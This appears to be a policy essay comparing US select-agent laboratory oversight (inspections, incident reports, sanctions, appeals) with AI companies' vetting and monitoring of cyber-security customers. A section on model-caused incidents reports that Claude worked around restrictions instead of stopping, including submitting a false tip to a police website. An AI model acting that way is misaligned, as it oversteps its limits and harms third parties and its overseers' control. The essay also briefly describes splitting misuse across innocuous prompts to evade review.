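The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. Some had several purposes, so the table counts each inspection under its main purpose.

| Type | Purpose | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Check the riskiest parts of a registration, and often whether the laboratory fixed earlier problems | 141 |
| Renewal | Review every registered room and document before renewing a certificate | 24 |
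| Amendment | Check a change, such as new laboratory space | 15 |
| Maximum containment | Check laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level | 9 |
| New entity | Check an applicant before it gets a certificate | 5 |
| Compliance | Look into a compliance problem | 2 |

Renewal inspections were rare that year because most laboratories had just had one. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures* lists 120 in 2022 and 83 in 2023.

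The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described a typical inspection in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). One or two inspectors can cover a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one may take up to ten inspectors a couple of weeks. They walk through the rooms, interview staff, count vials and use checklists on safety, security, training and records.

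How often inspectors visit depends on the laboratory. The CDC gives each laboratory it oversees a complexity score, which rises with factors such as size, Tier 1 agents, work with animals and past violations. According to a Federal Select Agent Program presentation on inspections, laboratories that score 100 or more can expect a visit every year between registration renewals, while the others can expect only one in that period. A site that only stores agents, or holds none, will probably get a remote inspection instead. APHIS inspects all the laboratories it oversees every year.

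The program starts discussing dates for a renewal inspection with laboratories up to six months ahead. For an unannounced visit, the lead inspector calls the day before or the same day.

### Grading and closing findings

Inspectors grade each violation they find as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives examples. An out-of-date list of approved staff is a low-level violation. Failing to audit the inventory when a lead scientist leaves is moderate. Letting someone without FBI approval gain access to an agent is serious, as is keeping such poor records that nobody could tell whether a vial was missing.

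From 2019 to 2023, inspectors recorded 2,582 low, 700 moderate and 164 serious findings, so only about 5% were serious.

The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send its final report within 30 business days of the Monday after a visit. In its summary for 2025, the program says it issued 164 final reports, took 19 business days on average and met the target 88% of the time. A lapse in government funding that autumn delayed 19 of the 20 late reports. Delays were much worse in 2016, when some of the CDC's reports took up to 224 business days and 27% were late, according to GAO. The program aims to report urgent findings within ten business days. It had two in 2025 and notified the laboratories in four and eight days.

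To close a finding, the laboratory uploads proof that it has fixed the problem, and the program decides whether the proof is good enough. The program can also mark a finding "conditionally closed" if the fix is incomplete but needs no further action for now. A laboratory with many serious or repeated violations must fix them all within 30 days or agree to a longer corrective action plan, and it risks losing its registration if it does neither. Two laboratories were on such plans in 2024, and one of the plans had started in 2020.

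About 3% of the findings from 2019 to 2023 (119) were repeats. This suggests that laboratories usually fix the problems inspectors point out, but a verification visit covers only part of a registration and could miss a problem that has returned.

### Whether surprise visits find more

*Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections* (Bjork and Sosin, 2017) is the most detailed study of inspection findings. Bjork and Sosin took the findings from 296 inspections that the CDC led in 2014 and 2015, sorted them by subject and scored each for risk. They counted 1,153 findings about safety and 1,114 about security.

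Findings from unannounced inspections were more often in the upper risk levels than those from announced inspections. The shares were 21% and 12% for safety, and 18% and 7% for security.

Inspection results also varied by type of laboratory. Commercial laboratories had the highest median risk score per inspection (17), and state and local government laboratories had the lowest (8). Maximum-containment laboratories scored worse than others on safety but better on security. Laboratories that were registered but held no select agents had no high-risk security findings, so inspectors could reasonably spend less time there.

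The result on surprise visits is less reliable than it looks because the CDC didn't choose those laboratories at random. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the CDC's parent department, reviewed 500 inspections from 2013 to 2015. *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (HHS OIG, 2017) reports that 20 of the 25 compliance inspections were unannounced. A specific problem had prompted those visits, so inspectors would probably have found something serious even if they had given notice.

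The inspector general's counts are also mixed. Unannounced renewal inspections produced a median of 22 findings, compared with 13 for announced ones, but only 11 of the renewal inspections were unannounced. Unannounced verification visits produced fewer findings than announced ones, 9 compared with 14.

Later figures don't show whether unannounced inspections find more serious problems. In 2021, when every inspection was announced because of the pandemic, inspectors recorded 34 serious findings. In 2023, when 41% were unannounced, they recorded 28. The program makes about 140 verification visits a year. If it chose at random which ones to announce, it would have a useful comparison within two or three years. Until then, surprise visits seem worth making, since a laboratory with six months' warning can tidy up.

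### Failures that inspections didn't prevent

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, then sent samples to other CDC laboratories that had less protection. Some of the bacteria may have survived, and dozens of staff may have come into contact with them. The CDC called this "a serious and unacceptable incident which should never have happened," according to HSToday. The US Government interagency working group's *Culture of Biosecurity Training Materials* (2019) includes the case.

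The next month, smallpox vials several decades old turned up in a Food and Drug Administration storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In May 2015 the Defense Department learned that an Army laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been shipping live anthrax by mistake. Over 12 years it had sent the bacteria to nearly 200 laboratories around the world. According to GAO, nobody fell seriously ill in either incident.

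The smallpox was in a forgotten, unregistered box, so better inspections of registered rooms would not have found it. The Dugway shipments weaken the case for inspections more, because on a three-year cycle the laboratory would have had about four full inspections while they continued.

Both anthrax incidents involved inactivation, the process of killing a pathogen so that people can study it safely elsewhere. Inspectors using a checklist can confirm that a laboratory has a written procedure, but not that the procedure kills every spore. Some of the experts GAO consulted thought that the program had paid too little attention to whether procedures worked, and that this may have contributed to the incidents. The program replied that laboratories are responsible for validating their own procedures.

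The program didn't know how often inactivation failed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) reports that the program counted ten such incidents from 2003 to 2015, but GAO found others. The program had missed some partly because it didn't ask laboratories to identify them on its reporting form. New rules in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their inactivation procedures, and inactivation now counts toward the complexity score. Both changes are sensible, but they came only after the program had learned from the failures what to look for.

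### Counting vials

In 2017 GAO concluded that inspections might not target the highest-risk activities, partly because the program had never formally assessed which activities posed the most risk. Many of the experts and laboratory staff it spoke to were concerned about how much time inspectors spent counting vials and checking inventory records. Counting vials would not reveal a thief who took a little from one and grew more. Laboratory staff also complained that inspectors checked whether nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert."

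APHIS officials defended the emphasis on security by saying that Congress had set up the program after terrorist attacks and that inspectors can check a lock much more easily than they can judge whether someone handles a virus safely. Locks are easier to check, but that is a poor reason to spend an inspector's day on them. Counting vials does discourage people from taking a whole vial, and it catches sloppy records, but counting only a random sample would provide most of both benefits in much less time.

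The program has since started to schedule inspections by risk. As of September 2020, it combined a score based on each laboratory's registration with one based on its past violations. GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, which was generous, because it had asked the program to identify the riskiest *activities* and the scores rank laboratories. Inspectors can use the scores to decide which laboratories to visit more often, but not what to examine there.

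### Reports of theft, loss and release

Inspectors spend only a few weeks a year at even the riskiest laboratory, so the program relies on laboratories to report problems themselves. A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately and send a full form within seven days. A release means an agent escaped its primary barrier or a worker may have been exposed to it, for example through a spill, a torn glove or a needlestick.

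In 2024 the program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory. In the ninth, the laboratory recovered the missing material.

Unregistered sites sent in 190 of the 273 release reports. Most of these sites are diagnostic laboratories, where someone may handle a patient's sample on an open bench before tests show that it contains a select agent. Registration can therefore do little about these exposures. After the year's releases, 945 people received medical checks or treatment, 876 of them at unregistered sites, and none fell ill.

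Older figures are similar. Of the 727 reports the CDC received from 2004 to 2010, one was a confirmed loss. According to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), a fungus sample went missing during one of the 3,412 transfers in those years. The FBI concluded that a shipping facility had apparently destroyed it. Eleven workers were infected, but none died or infected anyone else.

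Over the same period, reports rose from 16 in the first year to 269 in 2010. The CDC officials who studied them thought the increase probably reflected better education about the rules. If so, the number of reports mostly measures how willing people are to report, and a rise can be a good sign.

Some laboratories may still not report incidents. HHS OIG found that 201 of 275 entities, or 73%, reported none from 2013 to 2015. CDC officials worried that laboratories that reported nothing for years might be more dangerous than those that reported regularly.

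At the CDC's request, the inspector general then surveyed 21 laboratories about reporting thefts, losses and releases. According to HHS OIG's *Entities’ Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), eight said fear of the consequences could discourage reporting, 11 wanted assurance that nobody would be punished for reporting, and seven had never reported anything.

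The inspector general found no evidence that these 21 were hiding incidents. The seven that reported none were smaller, averaging three laboratories each compared with nine for the rest, so they may have had nothing to report. But the inspector general relied on whether CDC inspectors had cited any of the 21 for failing to report. This was a weak test because it couldn't detect incidents that the inspectors had also missed.

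### Why no reported thefts proves little

Program officials told GAO in 2017 that they had received no reports of theft since the reporting rule began in 2003. The lack of reports does not establish that the rules work, for several reasons.

Laboratories didn't have to report thefts before 2003, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Thefts may have been just as rare without the rules.

The most serious kind of theft is also the hardest to notice. If the Justice Department was right about Bruce Ivins, he took spores from a flask in his own care. Because the flask itself never went missing, the institute had nothing to report.

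Fourteen years is also a short time for such a rare event. Even if laboratories noticed one theft every five years on average, they would have a 6% chance of noticing none in 14 years. If they noticed only one in ten thefts, the true rate could be two a year.

The program could learn more by testing laboratories. An official could add harmless dummy vials to a laboratory's inventory, remove a few with the director's permission, and see how long the staff took to notice. This would test only whether staff detect the theft of whole vials, but it would show how reliable a report of "no thefts" is.

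### What an AI company can see

Anthropic requires everyone in its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention unless they are exempt. Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and people review the flags by default. Anthropic sees much more of users' work than a laboratory inspector would, but much less of their workplace.

| | Laboratory inspection | Monitoring a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
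| How often | From yearly to once between renewals | Potentially every request |
| What it covers | Rooms, equipment, records and interviews | Prompts and outputs |
| What it misses | Most of what people do between visits | What people do outside the model, and whether a target's owner agreed to a test |
| How it checks security | Inspectors look for themselves | Some settings automatically, the rest on the customer's word |

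Stored logs help reviewers detect misuse that is spread over many requests. A user might ask in one prompt how a login page works, in another how to get past a particular check, and in a third how to hide traffic. Each request is normal in a tester's job. A reviewer who can read all three, along with the name of the target, is more likely to spot an attack on a company that never agreed to a test.

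An organization that already has a data retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the cyber program for internal work with zero data retention. Anthropic can presumably still block a request as it arrives, but without a history of requests, its staff can't go back a month later to look for a pattern. Anthropic doesn't explain in its guide how an organization qualifies for an exemption.

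Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Anthropic's models, doesn't yet support human review of flags, so for now the cyber program is open there only to organizations that have the exemption. These are the customers whose work Anthropic can review least.

Monitoring has its own version of the missing-theft problem. If Anthropic reports that it caught 12 abusive customers in a year, readers can't tell whether there were 13 or 1,300 in total. But Anthropic can measure how many it misses much more easily than laboratories can. Its staff could pose as customers and try to misuse the models without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers caught 60 of 100 such attempts, the 12 real cases would suggest about 20 in total. Real attackers may be more inventive than Anthropic's staff, so the true number could be higher. Even so, a published detection rate would be much more informative than a count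 of banned accounts.

### Clients' secrets

Security work produces unusually sensitive logs. A testing firm's prompts can contain a client's source code, passwords and a list of unfixed flaws, and the firm's contract may forbid sharing any of this. Keeping the logs to prevent attacks also creates a new target, because an intruder who stole them from Anthropic could learn how to break into many companies.

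A firm that can't accept retention can turn to alternatives, such as running an open-weight model on its own machines, and Anthropic would then see none of its work. But a malicious employee or a reseller would want a firm that Anthropic can't monitor.

Anthropic should keep logs by default, even when they contain data from a testing firm's clients. The worst misuse harms people who never agreed to be involved, while clients can choose a testing firm and decide what to share with it. Firms should tell clients that an AI company will keep the data, and should remove passwords from prompts where they can. Anthropic should delete logs as soon as they stop being useful for detecting misuse, and let reviewers open only what they need to assess a flag.

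Anthropic is also working on a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organizations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. This would remove the single large target, but a customer who controls the storage might be able to delete evidence of misuse.

Laboratories keep their own records too, but refusing to let inspectors see and copy them is a serious violation. Anthropic should likewise suspend any customer that won't produce its logs when a flag needs review. Anthropic could also have the system send it a digital fingerprint of each log entry, a short code that changes if anyone edits the entry. It could then tell whether the customer had altered or deleted anything, without holding the contents.

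The same approach could replace zero data retention. A bank that tests its own systems has good reasons to keep the results from an outside company, but it should still keep its own logs. If one of its testers attacked somebody else, the bank would need them as much as Anthropic would.

### Checking promises without a visit

Laboratories' self-inspections provide some evidence about how far Anthropic can trust its customers' promises to have security controls, such as background checks. Each laboratory must inspect itself every year, but when HHS OIG surveyed 24 federal inspectors, 15 said these inspections weren't always thorough enough.

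Outside inspectors keep finding problems too. An early HHS OIG review of 11 universities that held select agents found serious security weaknesses at all of them. From 2013 to 2015, the CDC recorded at least two possible violations at every one of the 275 entities it inspected, with a median of 22. Many were minor, and laboratories have far more rules to follow than software teams. Still, some AI customers probably lack controls they promised to have.

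Spot checks would be a better version of the surprise inspection than visits to thousands of offices, since a reviewer could check almost everything in an office by video call. Anthropic could pick one test at random from a customer's logs and ask the customer for the target owner's written permission within 48 hours. In the same message, it could ask for evidence of one other control, such as a recent background check.

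With 1,000 organizations on Red Team Access, spot-checking each one twice a year would take 1,000 hours at half an hour per check, or about half of one employee's year. If an organization lacked permission for 10% of its tests, two checks would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of those tests, and ten would have a 65% chance. Anthropic should therefore check every organization occasionally, to make cheating risky, and check those with unusual logs much more often.

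These checks need logs, so they wouldn't work for customers with zero data retention. An outside auditor could do the same checks using records those customers keep themselves.

### When the model causes the incident

Laboratories report far more accidents than thefts. The same may be true of AI models, which can do damage their users never asked for.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

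In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, Fortune and The Business Times reported. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Vetting could not have prevented the incident, because the model was working for Anthropic itself, and keeping logs wasn't enough either. If Anthropic can take two months to detect and report an incident in its own work, a customer with a small security team could easily do worse.

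The most useful protection is physical containment or its closest software equivalent. A biologist works inside a safety cabinet so that a spill stays in the cabinet. Similarly, a model that tests a network should be able to reach only the addresses that the owner has approved, and a separate system that the model can't change should enforce this limit. Any attempt to reach another address should stop the run and alert a person.

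Anthropic requires controls on outbound traffic for its two higher tiers, although its guide doesn't specify how strict they must be. Anthropic should require a list of approved addresses for each offensive test. Defense Access doesn't need such a list for reading code or analyzing malicious files on an isolated machine, but it does when a model can act on live systems by itself.

The companies should also require customers to report incidents, both stolen accounts and actions the model took on its own. Anthropic's guide to the program mentions no such duty. A short form would be enough, as long as it includes a question about whether the model went beyond its instructions. The laboratory program lost track of failed inactivations partly because its form had no question about them.

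Customers will report more if they don't expect to lose access for an honest mistake. Joseph Kanabrocki, a biosafety dean at the University of Chicago, told CIDRAP News that separating workplace exposures from thefts and losses could encourage laboratories to report. AI companies could similarly treat a model's unintended actions as accidents, unless the customer hid them or had switched off the controls. The companies should then share the details with one another, because another company's model may well get around a restriction in the same way.

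## Choosing who decides, who punishes and who hears appeals

People are less likely to report an accident to someone who can punish them for it. Several federal bodies share the work of admitting, inspecting and punishing laboratories, while in the AI programs the company that sells access does almost all of the equivalent work itself.

### Who does what

| Job | Laboratories | Anthropic's cyber program |
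|---|---|---|
| Admit and inspect organizations | CDC and APHIS | Anthropic |
| Check individuals | FBI | Anthropic for the applicant, employers for most colleagues |
| Seek fines | HHS OIG, or an investigations office within APHIS | Nobody |
| Prosecute | Justice Department | Justice Department, under general criminal law |
| Hear appeals | The department that made the decision, then the courts | No separate body |

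The CDC can suspend a laboratory's registration but can't fine it. For a fine, the CDC has to refer the case to HHS OIG, which decides whether to seek a penalty. The laboratory can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. APHIS handles fines through its own Investigative and Enforcement Services. Either agency can refer possible crimes to the FBI, but only prosecutors can bring charges.

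A laboratory has 30 days to appeal a suspension or revocation in writing. The appeal goes to the department that imposed the sanction, so the first review isn't very independent, although the laboratory can challenge the final decision in federal court. Appealing doesn't let the laboratory keep working with select agents. In a 2021 letter that USDA (2022) released after a records request, officials told one laboratory that it would have to store its select agents securely and stop all work with them during an appeal. This is sensible if the laboratory might be leaking a virus, but it means a slow appeal can do as much damage as the sanction.

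### Regulators with laboratories of their own

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories run by its own parent agencies, the CDC and APHIS. GAO's 2017 review concluded that the program was therefore not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversees. Many of the experts GAO consulted doubted that the program could be fully independent when it inspected its parent agencies.

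The agencies had tried to solve this by swapping inspections. Under a 2012 agreement, APHIS was to lead inspections of CDC laboratories. A March 2015 amendment put the CDC in charge of inspecting every laboratory owned by the Department of Agriculture. APHIS then led at least three of those inspections, including one at a laboratory it owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment.

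Even when the agencies followed the agreement, the swap was only partial. CDC inspectors still helped inspect CDC laboratories because they knew more about human pathogens, and some APHIS inspectors said they depended on the CDC's expertise.

The agencies have since acted on all of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO's updates, under a December 2017 procedure the CDC and APHIS confirm before and after each inspection that neither is leading one of its own laboratory. An outside review in March 2019 made eight further recommendations about independence, and a senior official said an independent board would regularly assess the risks of the program's structure.

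These changes are useful, but the program is still part of the two agencies. Great Britain gives the same job to an independent health and safety agency. American officials argue that keeping the program inside CDC and APHIS lets inspectors consult the agencies' scientists about unfamiliar techniques, and that it helped them respond quickly to the Dugway anthrax shipments. Speed in an emergency is the stronger argument, because an independent agency could consult the same scientists.

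The program suspended or revoked ten registrations from 2003 to 2016, too few to show whether it has been lenient with federal laboratories. Only one of the ten was federal. Federal laboratories make up 13% of registered entities, a share that has changed little since 2015, so equal treatment would produce about one federal case in ten. But they hold 30% of access approvals, so if violations rise with the number of staff, we might expect three.

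When GAO reported in 2017, no federal laboratory had ever been fined. HHS OIG had decided not to fine them because the government would only be paying itself, and because the office thought corrective action plans worked better. Those are reasonable grounds for not issuing fines, but they don't explain why the program referred various laboratories to HHS OIG for failing to kill pathogens completely and did not refer HHS's own laboratories for two such incidents in 2014. The program adopted written criteria for referrals in 2017, which should make such omissions easier to spot.

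### From closer monitoring to prison

The Federal Select Agent Program publishes the sanctions it can impose and examples of what leads to them. The table lists the sanctions from mildest to most severe, then the referrals the program can make to other bodies.

| Action | When the program uses it | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased monitoring | A laboratory has trouble complying or repeats violations | No figure published |
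| Corrective action plan | Several serious, moderate or repeated violations suggest a wider failure | Two laboratories, one of which joined that year |
| Partial suspension | Stopping one activity, or one scientist's work, would remove a danger | None |
| Full suspension | A violation creates an imminent danger | None |
| Revocation | The laboratory is unwilling or unable to comply, and the danger remains | None |
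| Referral for a possible fine | Serious violations | One, to APHIS's investigators |
| Notification to the FBI | Possible crimes and other security problems | 14 |

Fines can reach $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for a laboratory. Criminal penalties include up to five years in prison.

The one laboratory referred for a possible fine in 2024 had broken the rules on inventories and records. The 14 notifications to the FBI were less alarming than they sound. Nine were about that year's losses, nearly all of which were record-keeping errors. One was about a suspected phishing email, and another was about a trespasser who never entered a registered room.

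The absence of suspensions could mean that laboratories fix problems before they become dangerous, or that the program is reluctant to shut them down. Some laboratories may also leave before the program can revoke their registration. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, 105 entities withdrew between 2015 and 2024. The three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed select agents, which is probably true of most of the others. Still, the program could publish how many entities withdrew with serious violations unresolved.

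### A university's fine and a scientist's prison sentence

In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne *Brucella*. The university should have told the CDC immediately but didn't. It also failed to report that three other workers had antibodies suggesting exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever. A small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered both failures in 2007 through public-records requests. The CDC then suspended all of the university's select agent work, and in February 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million, the maximum fine for two violations.

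In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, told the university that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to investigate. Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials, then withdrew it. Prosecutors charged him with 69 crimes.

The jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI about the vials but convicted him on 47 other counts. Forty-four were about money, mainly from his research contracts, and three were about plague samples he had shipped to Tanzania without the right permit. He received a two-year prison sentence.

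Texas A&M was fined after hiding an infection, while Butler went to prison after reporting missing vials, though his convictions weren't for making that report. But the FBI might never have examined his contracts if he hadn't made it, and other scientists noticed. Many cases like this would weaken a system that relies on people to report their own accidents, even if each conviction is sound.

Aviation handles this problem better. American pilots can report near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish them, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The AI companies could pay an outside body to collect reports of models that went beyond their instructions. Customers would still have to tell Anthropic or OpenAI about stolen accounts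 so that the company could shut them down at once. A report would not protect anyone who attacked a system deliberately.

### How the AI companies punish customers

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its "sole discretion," according to the guide to its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's application form for Daybreak requires applicants to be willing to answer more questions after they are admitted. Neither company can fine a customer the way a government can, so each company's main penalty is taking away access. A testing firm that has built its business around a model could lose its clients if it loses access.

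Anthropic can impose a milder penalty than removal by moving a team from Red Team Access to Defense Access. But the guide doesn't explain which violations lead to which penalty. Anthropic should publish a list like the one for laboratories. For example, a team that adds someone from another department might get a warning, and one that can't show permission for a test might lose Red Team Access until it can. A team that deliberately attacked a hospital without permission should lose all access, and Anthropic should tell the police.

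Such a list would help honest customers but give little help to attackers, who already know that attacking a hospital is against the rules. It would also make it easier to check whether Anthropic treats a large customer as strictly as a small one.

### Refused applicants have fewer rights than banned users

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide to its cyber program describes a formal appeal for rejected applicants. Anthropic lets them reapply after a week but doesn't promise to explain what was wrong with the first application. OpenAI lets only some reapply.

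OpenAI does give reasons in one situation, when an individual loses access because their account no longer meets the security or plan requirements. The notice identifies the problem, and the person can fix it and reapply. This is a good practice, and it shows that the company can explain some decisions without helping attackers.

Two threads on OpenAI's community forum show how frustrating the lack of an appeal can be. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the researcher whom Anthropic had admitted suspected that OpenAI rejected them because they had mistakenly applied as an organization first. A colleague on the same team got in after several attempts on different devices. OpenAI's support staff replied that the program did not allow retries or appeals. OpenAI has since relaxed that rule slightly.

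In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user reports being among those who lost Daybreak Blue through OpenAI's technical error. The new check found this user ineligible, and support said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Both reports are one-sided, and the users may have been ineligible for a good reason. But if the second user's report is accurate, nobody they could reach had the power to correct a mistake that OpenAI admitted.

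People whose accounts are banned have more options than researchers who fail an identity check, who may not be able to appeal. Anthropic gives banned users an appeal form, and its safeguards team can investigate. OpenAI's usage policies, as reproduced by the document-tracking site ConductAtlas, also let users appeal enforcement decisions they think are mistaken.

Hearing appeals should not be too much work for the companies. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, so it could handle a few hundred from security professionals. It overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of the appeals, but that rate is weak evidence of how often the cyber program makes mistakes because it covers every kind of account and every reason for a ban.

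A reviewer who did not work on the original application should decide each appeal within two weeks. If Anthropic turned down 1,000 cyber applicants a year and 20% appealed, the 200 appeals would take one person ten weeks of full-time work at two hours each.

Customers who lose access need a faster process. Anthropic should be able to suspend them first and explain later, because an attacker could do a lot of damage in two weeks. But unless the suspected misuse is serious, it should let them keep Defense Access while they appeal. A security team could then carry on analyzing malicious software, whereas a laboratory that appeals has to stop all its select agent work.

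### Warning other companies

The guides from Anthropic and OpenAI don't mention either company warning the other when it removes a customer. Without such a warning, a firm that Anthropic expelled for attacking a hospital could apply to OpenAI the next day. The laboratory system doesn't have this problem, because every laboratory relies on the same government approvals.

American banks offer a model. Many report to a company called ChexSystems when they close an account for fraud or unpaid debts, and other banks check its records before opening an account. Federal law lets people see their file and dispute mistakes.

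AI companies could share confirmed cases of serious misuse in the same way, including the reason for the removal. They shouldn't share ordinary refusals, which may be due to something as minor as a blurry passport photo. Each company should make its own decision about a reported customer. An agreement among competitors to reject the same customers could break antitrust law, and it would turn one company's mistake into a ban from the whole market.

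### Leaving decisions to the companies

The best argument for company vetting is speed. Anthropic can change its tiers in the week it releases a model, and it aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. It also has the logs, knows what its models can do and can cut off a suspicious user within minutes, and no outside body could match all of this.

The main problem is that the companies have a financial interest in the result. Each approval brings in revenue, which encourages them to be lenient. They also sell their own security products, including Anthropic's code scanner and OpenAI's Daybreak, which OpenAI describes as a cybersecurity product suite. Some of the security firms that apply are therefore competitors, and an outsider couldn't tell if a firm was turned down for that reason.

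This conflict is worse than the one GAO found at APHIS, because APHIS doesn't profit when its inspectors overlook a problem at one of its own laboratories. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the staff who review applications should at least report to someone who isn't responsible for sales.

When each company vets its own users, standards can also differ between companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI vet carefully but a third company with an equally capable model does not, attackers will use the third company's model.

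### A government license

A license could close that gap. Congress could require a license for anyone who wants a model with its cyber safeguards lowered, and make every company check for one. The government could search applicants' criminal and classified records, and anyone denied a license would have a right to know why and to appeal in court. Elected officials would be accountable for the rules, which seems right if these decisions affect the security of power grids and banks.

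Lying to a company can be a crime, just as lying to the government is, so the threat of prosecution is a smaller advantage of government vetting than it seems. Larry Wayne Harris, for example, pleaded guilty to wire fraud after deceiving a private supplier.

The strongest objection is that licensing would be slow and require many staff. In 2017 the Federal Select Agent Program had 62 inspector positions for 276 laboratories, or one for every four or five laboratories. At that rate, 10,000 organizations would need more than 2,200 inspectors. Reviewing a software team takes much less work than inspecting a containment laboratory, but even a tenth of that number would be more than three times the program's 2017 inspector positions. By the time they were hired, the models they were meant to protect might no longer be ahead of others.

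A licensing agency could have conflicts of interest too. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its work, so it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed. Defenders would have reason to worry if it helped decide who could use the best tools for finding flaws, especially foreign defenders, after the June export control order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency. A civilian agency should therefore issue any licenses, with the NSA's role limited to reporting specific threats.

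### An accredited third party

A third design would extend the shared credential for security researchers to organizations. An independent body would vet both researchers and organizations, and every AI company would accept its approval. The body would have no models to sell or rivals to exclude, and it could hear appeals. Smaller AI companies that can't afford their own vetting teams could also use it. Anthropic already relies on outside judgments to some extent when it accepts testing accreditations.

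The design would create new incentives to approve too many applicants. If applicants paid the body, it would have a financial reason to approve them, and if several bodies competed, applicants would choose the most lenient. The AI companies should jointly fund a single body but have no say in individual cases.

A break-in at such a body would also affect every company at once. The web has had this problem with certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for sites including Google's. Browsers trusted the certificates automatically. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks.

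That case suggests that AI companies should be free to suspend an approved user whose behavior looks dangerous, and to stop accepting the body's approvals if it proves careless. They would still have to explain a suspension, and the user could appeal to the body.

Companies need only accept the body's findings about who an applicant is, whether the organization is real and whether its testers are qualified. Those facts are the same for every model. Requiring a company to accept an approval for every purpose would be too strict, because the risk of giving someone access depends on what the model can do.

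### What the US government checks now

In 2026 the United States added several arrangements that could easily be mistaken for a licensing system. Only one of them vets users.

| Arrangement | What it checks | Does it vet users? | Is it mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint review for Specialized Access | Organizations that apply for Anthropic's top tier | Yes | Only for those applicants, under Anthropic's rules |
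| Testing framework of August 2026 | How well new models can hack | No | No |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | AI companies | No | No |

The testing framework came from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It assesses models' offensive abilities before their release, and companies can choose whether to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The NSA has a key role, but its deputy director did not say which companies are participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The tests could help a company decide which models to restrict, but they provide no information about the people who will use those models.

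The accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the standards require.

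The joint review for Specialized Access is the closest thing to a license, but it lacks a license's protections. Anthropic's guide doesn't name the agency involved or explain who decides if the government and the company disagree. A rejected applicant might not know which of them objected. If the government refused a license directly, the applicant could normally demand reasons and go to court. Challenging a private company's decision that relied on the government's advice would be much harder. Anthropic should tell applicants when the government objected, and the government should offer them a review, even if it has to keep some evidence secret.

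The best arrangement would probably use a different design for each type of access. Companies should keep deciding who gets Defense Access, where speed matters most and a mistake does the least harm. A third party should verify applicants for Red Team Access and hear their appeals. The government should screen people for Specialized Access, where foreign intelligence services are the main worry.

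Creating the third party could take a year or more, but the auditors should be in place within weeks. The standards due in January could require the auditors to examine how each company vets its users. An auditor could randomly sample 100 approved and 100 rejected applications from each company, judge them again without seeing the original decisions, and publish how often it disagreed. It should also check whether the company rejects competing security firms more often than similar firms that don't compete with it.

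## Counting the cost of compliance

Vetting also takes applicants time and money. The CDC posted its revised select agent rule in December 2002. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the rule would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement the next year. The highest figure is about 31 times the lowest, probably because some laboratories needed little more than better locks while others had to rebuild.

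The government has since published several detailed estimates of the hours laboratories spend on the program's paperwork, but the estimates are so low that they are useful only as a minimum.

### The official hours

CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review* (2024) estimates that the paperwork takes 3,504 hours a year, or about 15 hours for each of the 233 laboratories in the calculation. The table shows the main items.

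| Paperwork | CDC's estimate |
|---|---|
| Applying for registration | 5 hours |
| Amending a registration | 1 hour each, with five a year for laboratories that make changes |
| Security, biosafety and incident response plans | 1 hour a year for each plan |
| Recording staff training | 1 hour a year |
| Documenting the yearly self-inspection | 1 hour a year |
| Keeping other records | 30 minutes a year |
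| Requesting a shipment | 1.5 hours |
| Reporting a theft, loss or release | 1 hour |

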